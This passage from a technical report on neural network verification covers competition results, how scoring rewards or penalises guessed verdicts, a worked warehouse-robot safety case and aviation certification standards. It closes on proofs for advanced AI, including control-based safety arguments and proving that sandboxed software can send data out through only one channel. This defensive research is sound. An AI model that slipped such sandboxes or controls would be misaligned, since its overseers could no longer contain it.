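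These rates depend heavily on which problems the organisers include. One benchmark uses six image classifiers for which α,β-CROWN had already analysed 60,000 problems, timing out on 5% of them with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The benchmark's author then picked 60 problems for the competition, including 18 of those timeouts and 18 others that had taken more than 100 seconds. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 (37%) undecided.

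Two benchmarks, with 92 problems in total, concern closed loops and test whether neural certificates meet their one-step conditions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 92, proving 74 and finding violations in the other 18. A violation refutes the certificate, but the policy may still satisfy its specification.

### Closed loops over a fixed horizon

ARCH-COMP is a competition for tools that verify physical systems, and one category covers systems with neural controllers. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, which contain 23 problems. Every property has a fixed time horizon. The table gives the number of decisions the controller makes within that horizon and the verdicts that at least one tool reached. These verdicts are for the original problems, except in the VerticalCAS rows, which use a simplified pilot.

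| Task | Horizon | Decisions | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 50 | True |
| Oscillating cart, stay in bounds | 20 s | 20 | True |
| Oscillating cart, reach a goal (2 controllers) | 5 s | 10 | True for both |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 50 | True |
| VerticalCAS aircraft avoidance (8 variants) | 10 s | 10 | 3 True, 5 False |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 20 | True |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 1 s and 0.4 s | 20 | 1 True, 1 False |
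| Airplane | 2 s | 20 | False |
| Attitude control | 3 s | 30 | True |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | True |
| Robot navigation (2 controllers) | 6 s | 30 | True for both |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | Unknown |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 500 | Unknown |

The totals are 14 True, 7 False and 2 Unknown, essentially the same as in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues give running times but no common time limit. In the longest run, the tool CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds to prove the quadrotor property by splitting the starting region into 1,024 pieces. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds.

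Cart-pole requires ten times as many decisions as any other task, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on it because of this high control frequency. They attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear speed limit.

A tick in a results table may apply to a much smaller problem than the original. CORA's table marks cart-pole as verified, but only for a starting region with 40% of the original width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of its volume. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor property as posed, but it did prove it for a region one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

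In VerticalCAS, the original property must hold for every pilot acceleration in the permitted range, but the tools checked only two rules for choosing the acceleration: always the middle value, or always the value that brings the aircraft closer together. A False under either rule is a violation of the original property, but a True shows only that the property holds under that rule. The original property is therefore False for three of the four starting climb rates. It remains Unknown for the fourth, which was True under both rules.

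### The price of a guess

If wrong answers cost nothing, a tool could gain points by guessing. Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong one costs w, and Unknown earns 0. A tool that is right with probability p gains from guessing, on average, only if

p·r > (1 − p)·w,  or  p > w/(r + w)

The 2026 results page of SV-COMP still refers to the 2024 scoring scheme described earlier, so its points are unchanged.

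| Verdict | If right | If wrong | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP, True or False | +10 | −150 | 93.75% |
| SV-COMP, False | +1 | −16 | 94.1% |
| SV-COMP, True | +2 | −32 | 94.1% |

SV-COMP doubles both the reward and the penalty for True, so a tool needs no more confidence to guess True than to guess False.

For True verdicts in VNN-COMP, the real threshold is lower than 93.75%. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a True unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. If other tools catch a wrong True with probability q, the average gain from guessing is

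10 − 160(1 − p)q

The expected gain from guessing is positive when (1 − p)q is below 1/16. If other tools catch half of all wrong Trues (q = 1/2), this requires confidence above 87.5%. If they catch none, the expected gain is positive at any confidence.

One entry, SobolBox, is designed to report True without a proof. It samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports True if the range it finds satisfies the property. This cannot prove safety, because the range is an under-approximation and may leave out unsafe outputs. The tool's description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition accepted 204 of these verdicts and penalised SobolBox only twice. Both penalties came on an image-generation benchmark, where the competition credited it with nine proofs, one more than any other tool.

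VNN-COMP also limits how much wrong answers can lower a tool's score on a benchmark. It scales each tool's points against the best tool's and counts a negative total as 0, so once a tool's total reaches 0, more wrong answers don't lower its score. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points on the sentence-classification benchmark, but 86 penalties reduced its total to −3,270, which counted as 0. If it had answered Unknown on those 86 problems, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

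### Evidence for False, and for True

A tool that reports a violation in VNN-COMP must supply the input that causes it. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the resulting output against the property. They ignore the output the tool reported. The check takes one run of the network, however long the tool took to find the input.

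Borderline cases are harder because computers round numbers. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. Suppose an output must never exceed 0.5 and its true maximum is 0.49995. One tool could prove the property while another submitted the input that gives 0.49995 as a counterexample, and both could count as correct.

The 2026 rules now require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region, and the counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if its output breaks the property exactly. A tool still earns full points if the output misses breaking the property by up to 0.0001, so two tools can give contradictory verdicts and both score.

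Invalid evidence can make a tool look less reliable than its verdicts are. The tool Agate received 955 penalties, and its author reports that a last-minute bug, since fixed, had corrupted its counterexamples. It received 661 penalties on the sentence-classification benchmark, where the best tools found 662 real violations, so many of its False verdicts may have been right.

A True verdict covers every input in a region, so no single run can confirm it. On a benchmark of 200 problems about small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold. The next-best tool proved 123, and nobody found a violation, so ACT received full credit.

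ACT's verdicts may be right, but the competition was unlikely to expose a mistake. The benchmark's developers had removed most problems with known violations, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. There is some reason to doubt the verdicts, because ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks and proved 35 properties on one set of image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 127.

For ordinary software, SV-COMP has a separate ranking for tools that validate the witnesses other tools produce. VNN-COMP has no equivalent for proofs.

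### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark can expose wrong True verdicts by including problems with known violations. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, does this with two simple networks and 60 problems, whose time limits averaged 150 seconds. Some of the problems contain counterexamples designed to be missed by the usual attacks, which follow the network's gradient towards worse outputs.

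| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 25 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 39 | 0 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 46 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 49 | 0 |

CORA and SuperSimple found none of the violations, but they received no penalties because they left those problems undecided. α,β-CROWN settled the most problems and would have placed first on the benchmark without its one penalty, but it scored 440 points to Vibecheck's 530.

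In 2026 the organisers did not use the planted answers to judge verdicts, although they plan to explore doing so. A tool that wrongly answered True on a planted violation was therefore penalised only if another tool found the violation.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles into networks. Half the puzzles have a solution, and each property fails exactly when its puzzle has one, so the author knows every answer. Four tools settled all 100 correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA one.

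### Rounding, and the system that actually runs

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after each operation, so two computers that add the same terms in a different order can get different outputs from the same network. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1.

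Fixing the software version makes the competition's checks repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit may still be valid on one implementation and invalid on another. Manino and colleagues found two such cases in their C-code replays. A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

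A verdict can also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. On ARCH-COMP's single pendulum, three tools returned True and the fourth, immrax, returned False. The benchmark's controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. immrax models the action as changing continuously, which makes a pendulum that starts at one corner of the starting region reach the safe range too late. Both verdicts can be right because they apply to different systems, so a proof for one system would not cover a device that behaved like the other.

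Reports can also contain mistakes. For attitude control, the ARCH-COMP results table lists immrax's verdict as False, but according to the text, immrax verified the property.

Sometimes the verified network is a replacement for the original, and a proof about the replacement does not carry over to the original. VNN-COMP's object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. Another benchmark uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree of networks originally used in a database index.

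### Proofs that a second program can check

A *proof-producing verifier* records its reasoning so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Consider again the small policy that halves a cart's distance from the centre. The cart starts at a position x between −1 and 1 m, and the property is that its next position, x′, is at most 0.6 m. The record could contain two cases:

- **x ≥ 0.** The network's equations reduce to x′ = ½x. The record says to multiply the limit x ≤ 1 by ½, which gives x′ ≤ 0.5. This contradicts the assumption that x′ is above 0.6.
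- **x ≤ 0.** The equations again give x′ = ½x, so x′ is at most 0, which contradicts the same assumption.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every position and repeats the arithmetic. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker can use exact fractions, so it would reject a proof that depended on a rounding error or a bug in the verifier.

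The proof record can be very long, since the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, and no tool had to supply them in 2026. Even a correct proof would cover only the network and property in the files, so it would not reveal a mistake in the physics or the controller's timing.

ACT uses a less demanding test that can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out. It runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that each result lies within the bounds ACT has computed. A result outside the bounds proves that they are wrong.

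Checkable proofs would also reduce the need to trust a verifier's developers. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished second overall with no penalties. The lack of penalties is encouraging, but it does not show that all 1,947 of its proofs are correct.

### How far the results scale

The controllers in ARCH-COMP have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The quadrotor's controller has about 9,000 weights and biases, and the docking controller, whose property no tool has proved as posed, has about 68,000. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 15 million times as many as the docking controller.

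Tools can handle much larger networks when they check only one decision. VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of their 200 properties undecided. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks' properties differ. Marzari and colleagues say transformers are hard to verify partly because their attention mechanism does not fit the piecewise-linear methods that many verifiers use.

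How a network was trained also affects how hard it is to verify. ARCH-COMP's two navigation controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the standard way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

Marzari and colleagues also report that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks, and only three of the methods in their comparison table cover more than one step. ARCH-COMP partly fills this gap with a neural-control category that has run eight times and lets tools compete on the same 12 benchmarks. However, the organisers still describe the properties in plain text rather than a standard machine-readable format, and tools do not always solve the same problem, as immrax's continuous controller shows. All the controllers are feedforward networks without memory,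 and no benchmark tests an unbounded property.

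## How should the three verdicts be reported and used in a safety argument?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A verdict can support one step of that argument, but only if the reader knows exactly what the verifier checked.

In an invented example, a warehouse robot drives straight towards a loading dock, and a learned policy sets its acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The robot can speed up or brake at up to 1 m/s². The engineers' model assumes that the sensors are exact and that the brakes deliver between 80% and 100% of the requested deceleration. The robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the dock for 60 steps, or 6 seconds, after which a parking brake locks its wheels. The robot starts between 2 and 12 m from the dock, at up to 2 m/s. The engineers divide the distances into 50 slices and the speeds into 20, which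 gives 1,000 regions of starting states, and run a verifier on each region. The verifier returns True for 900 regions, False for 20 and Unknown for 80.

### What each verdict supports

True means that no path from the region comes within 0.5 m of the dock during the 6 seconds, provided the brakes and sensors behave as the model assumes. The verdict does not cover a wet floor on which the brakes deliver only half the requested deceleration. *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024) states the same limit for proofs in general, which show that a system is correct "at the level of abstraction that it is presented".

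A False verdict should come with a path that engineers can replay, but they still have to judge what it means for the real robot. With the weakest brakes in the model, a robot travelling at speed v needs v²/1.6 metres to stop. In 15 of the 20 False regions, the closest and fastest starting states leave less room than that, so no policy could satisfy the property there. Retraining would not help in these regions, and the warehouse needs a lower speed limit near the dock. In the other five regions, a robot that braked at once would stop in time, so the fault lies in the policy.

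Engineers sometimes conclude that a violating path could never happen, perhaps because it requires brakes that weaken and recover ten times a second. They should remove that behaviour from the model, record the new assumption and run the verifier again. If they just discard the False verdict, they will not learn whether the region contains other, more realistic violations.

An Unknown verdict establishes neither safety nor danger, though it may correlate with danger for a particular tool on particular problems. On the competition benchmark with planted violations, for example, nearly all the properties that CORA left undecided were false, but only because the designers had set the benchmark up that way. The robot's engineers would need similar statistics for their own tool and problems before they could treat an Unknown as evidence of safety or danger.

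### What to record

This is a possible record for one of the 80 Unknown regions. The tool is invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | □≤60 (distance to dock at least 0.5 m) |
| Horizon | 60 steps of 0.1 s, or 6 s |
| Initial set | distance 3.0 to 3.2 m, speed 1.8 to 1.9 m/s |
| Policy | dock-7, two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, no memory, with a checksum of the weights |
| Model assumptions | exact sensors; brakes deliver 80–100% of the requested deceleration; level floor; no obstacles |
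| Tool and version | BoundCheck 2.1, interval bounds with splitting |
| Sound for | True, in exact arithmetic; False, after replay |
| Verdict | Unknown |
| Cause of Unknown | bounds too coarse: at step 24 the box still includes distances down to 0.41 m |
| Proof or counterexample | none; the closest approach in 10,000 simulations was 0.62 m |
| Resources spent | 212 s of a 600 s limit on 8 processor cores; stopped at the minimum piece size |

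From the last line, the next engineer can see that a longer time limit would not help, because the tool stopped before reaching the current one. Using smaller pieces or exact solving might help.

The record gives the horizon in both steps and seconds because the length of a step depends on the control rate. If someone later doubles the rate, 60 steps will cover only 3 seconds, and the robot may still be moving at the end of the horizon. The policy would need a new proof at the new rate anyway, because it would make its decisions at different times.

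The checksum ties the verdict to one set of weights, which matters because engineers often convert or compress a network before they install it. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says applicants should list the properties that the installed model must preserve and verify that no conversion or optimization has harmed them. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. It also suggests using solvers to find inputs that fool a network and adding them to the training data. The retrained network then needs new proofs.

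### Adding up 1,000 regions

At least 20 of the 1,000 regions contain a violation. If every Unknown region contains one too, the total is 100. The share of regions with a violation is therefore between 2% and 10%.

Describing the policy as "97.8% verified" would be misleading, because a weaker verifier could produce a higher figure. The 97.8% is 900/920, which leaves the 80 Unknown regions out of the denominator. If the verifier had timed out on 10 of the 20 False regions, the figure would rise to 900/910, or 98.9%, for the same policy. Reporting all three percentages (90% proved, 2% refuted, 8% undecided) avoids this problem.

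None of these percentages is a probability of failure. A region is False if even one of its starting states can lead to a violation, and the violation may occur only when the brakes are at their weakest. The robot may also start in some regions far more often than in others. The same caution applies to the percentages that the tool ProVe reports, which Mazouni and colleagues call a "violation rate".

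To get from regions to probabilities, engineers need to know how the robot is used. Let q_F be the probability that a run starts in a False region, and q_U the probability that it starts in an Unknown one. If the model is right, runs from True regions never fail, so

0 ≤ probability of failure ≤ q_F + q_U

Suppose 0.1% of the warehouse's logged runs start in False regions and 0.4% in Unknown ones. The failure probability is then at most 0.5% per run. In another warehouse, where the robot comes round a corner close to the dock, 30% of runs might start in the False regions. The verdicts would be the same, but the upper limit on the failure probability would be above 30%.

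### Three ways to handle an Unknown

The verdict is a matter of fact, but the decision to release the policy also depends on how much harm a failure would do and what the alternatives are. Suppose the engineers impose a speed limit that keeps the robot out of the 20 False regions, so only the 80 Unknown regions remain.

One option is to refuse to release the policy until the verdict is True for every region. This makes most sense when a failure could kill someone and the system has no safe state to retreat to, as with an aircraft that cannot simply stop. A firm rule is also harder to argue away under commercial pressure, and it gives developers a reason to train policies that tools can verify, as Mandal and colleagues did when they shrank their spacecraft's network. But the rule may hold back a good policy indefinitely. If the policy would replace an older controller that crashes more often,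 the delay leads to more crashes as well as costing money.

They could release the policy on the strength of testing and monitoring. The best argument for this is that the proofs show where to test. Suppose the engineers run 2,995 independent tests that start in the Unknown regions, in the proportions seen in real use, and none fails. They can then claim with 95% confidence that runs from those regions fail at most 0.1% of the time. Since only 0.4% of runs start there, the overall failure probability is at most

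0.004 × 0.001 = 0.000004

or 4 in a million. Without the proofs, they would need about 749,000 tests with no failures to support the same claim. The calculation relies on the 0.4% being right and on the tests matching real conditions. It also gives no protection against someone who deliberately steers the robot into its weak spots. And for a system that must fail less than once in a billion runs, even this method would need roughly 12 million tests.

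Or they could let the policy drive only from proved regions and hand all other starts to a *fallback controller*, usually a simple conventional one. The policy can then control most runs now, and each new proof adds more starts it can handle. The choice of controller should depend on where a run starts. A run from a True region may later pass through states in an Unknown region, but the proof already covers the whole run, so the fallback doesn't need to take over.

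A stronger version checks every step and does not depend on proofs about the network at all. Here the fallback is full braking, which is safe as long as

distance − 0.5 ≥ v²/1.6

Before each step, a monitor checks whether this condition would still hold after the policy's worst possible action, full acceleration for 0.1 seconds. At 1 m/s, the robot could travel 0.105 m in that step and would then need 0.756 m to stop from 1.1 m/s. The monitor must therefore take over if the robot is less than about 1.36 m from the dock. States that satisfy the condition form an inductive invariant, so the robot stays safe for unlimited time whatever the network does.

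Engineers still have to verify the monitor and the fallback. Marzari and colleagues observe that methods combining a learned policy with a safety certificate "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", and that researchers have mainly demonstrated runtime shields in small, discrete problems. A cautious fallback can also keep the system from doing its task, as when a robot that brakes whenever it is in doubt avoids hitting the dock but never reaches it.

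EASA's Issue 02 recommends a similar arrangement when an applicant cannot fully meet EASA's objectives for explaining a model or assuring its training. It suggests monitoring the output and, if necessary, disabling the AI and switching to a traditional backup. The protection should match the "residual risk/unknown", and the backup may have to be independent of the AI component. A robot whose monitor and policy share one faulty distance sensor would lack that independence. EASA adds that these measures cannot make up for gaps in other areas, such as the safety assessment of the whole system.

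### When a bounded True is enough

The warehouse robot needs only a bounded proof because its parking brake engages at 6 seconds, just as the robot arm locks after 3 seconds. The brake is therefore part of the safety case, and the engineers need separate evidence that it works.

The same proof covers every later run, provided that each one begins in a starting state for which the verdict was True. Often a person restores the starting state, for example by wheeling the robot back to the end of the aisle. The reset must then restore everything that affects the next run, which includes clearing the policy's memory if it has one. Wear is harder to deal with. If the brakes lose 0.01 percentage points of their strength on every run, they fall from 100% to 80% after 2,000 runs, and the model no longer describes the robot. As with the drifting cart, no single run would reveal the problem, so the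 brakes need regular tests.

### What aviation standards require of a proof

The main aviation guidance on formal evidence is RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, which is still current. It modifies DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, so that manufacturers can use proofs in place of some tests.

The tool vendor AbsInt's page *Relation to safety standards* quotes DO-333's definition of a sound analysis as one that "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". This definition requires soundness only for True. A tool that returned False after every failed proof would still meet it, so the reporting record needs a line listing the verdicts for which the tool is sound. DO-333 also limits the assurance to what the formal model includes, so "defining the limits of the model is essential".

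The model must be a *conservative representation*, meaning that anything true of the model is also true of the real system. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) gives an example of a model that is not conservative. A system switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs, x, y and z. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. In the simplified model, once z switches the power off, it stays off until the next x. This is false of the real system, and someone who relied on it might touch a live wire.

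According to the draft that Joyce quotes, analysis of a conservative representation often gives pessimistic results "but never unsound ones". In this report's terms, a pessimistic result is an Unknown from a coarse over-approximation. Joyce, who helped to draft the supplement, was not sure what evidence of soundness a certification authority should accept, or how an applicant could show that a model is conservative. He also pointed out that engineers often deliberately use non-conservative models because these models are good at finding faults. Such a model can support a verdict of False, after a replay, but not a verdict of True.

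An Unknown earns no credit under this scheme, so the applicant must meet the verification objective in another way, usually by testing. AbsInt explains that if a manufacturer uses any low-level testing to verify a component's low-level requirements, the entire component becomes subject to test-coverage analysis. Joyce reports that the drafting group thought it practical to establish coverage by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture. A manufacturer with proofs for 90% of a component's requirements might therefore have to do almost as much coverage work as one with none.

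Part of coverage analysis measures which code the tests have run, but this measure works poorly for learned policies. A typical neural network runs the same few lines of arithmetic for every input, so a handful of tests can execute all of them and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour.

The approach works for conventional software. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller used theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to produce certification evidence for a two-channel flight guidance system.

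### Guidance for machine learning

Guidance specific to machine learning is still being developed. In Issue 02, EASA calls formal methods promising for showing that a model is robust in adverse conditions, but finds them currently "limited to local evaluations". Closed-loop tools have since settled most of the small benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, so this assessment is now a little too pessimistic for small controllers, though still fair for large networks. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project between EASA and Collins Aerospace, examined where formal methods could support the design assurance of machine-learning systems, especially neural networks.

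Two objectives in Issue 02 are relevant to an inconclusive result. Under the first, applicants confirm that their verification is complete and justify every discrepancy. Under the second, they assess whether they have covered the objectives well enough or need an extra layer of protection. An applicant with 80 Unknown regions could record them under the first objective and use them to justify a fallback under the second.

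The guidance has developed since 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds systems that operate with no human present and reinforcement learning, which is the usual way to train the policies discussed here. That September, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argued that assurance effort should match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. Industry is also writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for certifying machine learning on aircraft. Kirov described it as still in development in a 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

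Carmakers use "unknown" in a different sense. ISO 21448 (2022), a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, calls for them to reduce both the hazardous scenarios they know about and those they have not yet thought of. A verifier's Unknown fits neither group, because the engineers know which starting states are in question but not whether any of them leads to a crash. A proof also does little to uncover scenarios that nobody put in the model. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

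*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. AMLAS divides the work into six stages, from defining the scope of the safety case to deploying the model, and provides a template argument for each. Verification can include both testing and formal proof. A developer who relies on a proof also has to argue that the formal property and its assumptions adequately represent the real requirement. For the robot, this means defending the 80% figure for the brakes. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to learned policies.

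### Can proofs carry the safety case for advanced AI?

Some researchers want proofs to do far more. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. A *world model* would describe mathematically how the system affects the world, a specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in the subtitle of *Provably Safe Systems*, where they call such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general, human-level abilities).

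In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols in a model and cannot strongly guarantee anything about the physical world. He argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the world's starting state in enough detail. For instance, to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body.

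Supporters of guaranteed safety reply that the world model need not be perfect. Where people are unsure which response is right, the model can include several, much as the robot's model includes a range of braking strengths. A monitor can also put the system into a safe mode when observations contradict the model, though this helps only if the contradiction shows up before the harm is done.

The engineers could make the robot's model more cautious by widening the braking range from 80–100% to 40–100% to cover wet floors. The stopping distance from 2 m/s would then double to 5 m, and the number of regions where no policy could guarantee safety would rise from 15 to 86. A narrow model may leave out what really happens, but widening it may allow so many possibilities that no useful system passes. Engineers can choose a sensible range for a warehouse robot by measuring its brakes on a wet floor,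 but nobody knows how to set the equivalent range for an AI system that persuades people or designs molecules. Dickson's objection is hard to answer for such systems.

Finding the proofs is a smaller problem, since an AI system can search for them and a simple program can check them. EASA's 2026 conference paper similarly argues that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. But a checker cannot confirm that the world model is right.

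*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument for advanced AI that do not depend on proofs: that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Formal verification could still strengthen the argument from control, because engineers design the controls themselves and can keep them simple. For example, they might use the specification of the operating system and hardware as the model and prove that software in a sandbox can send data out through only one channel. They would need other evidence to show that the messages sent through that channel are harmless.
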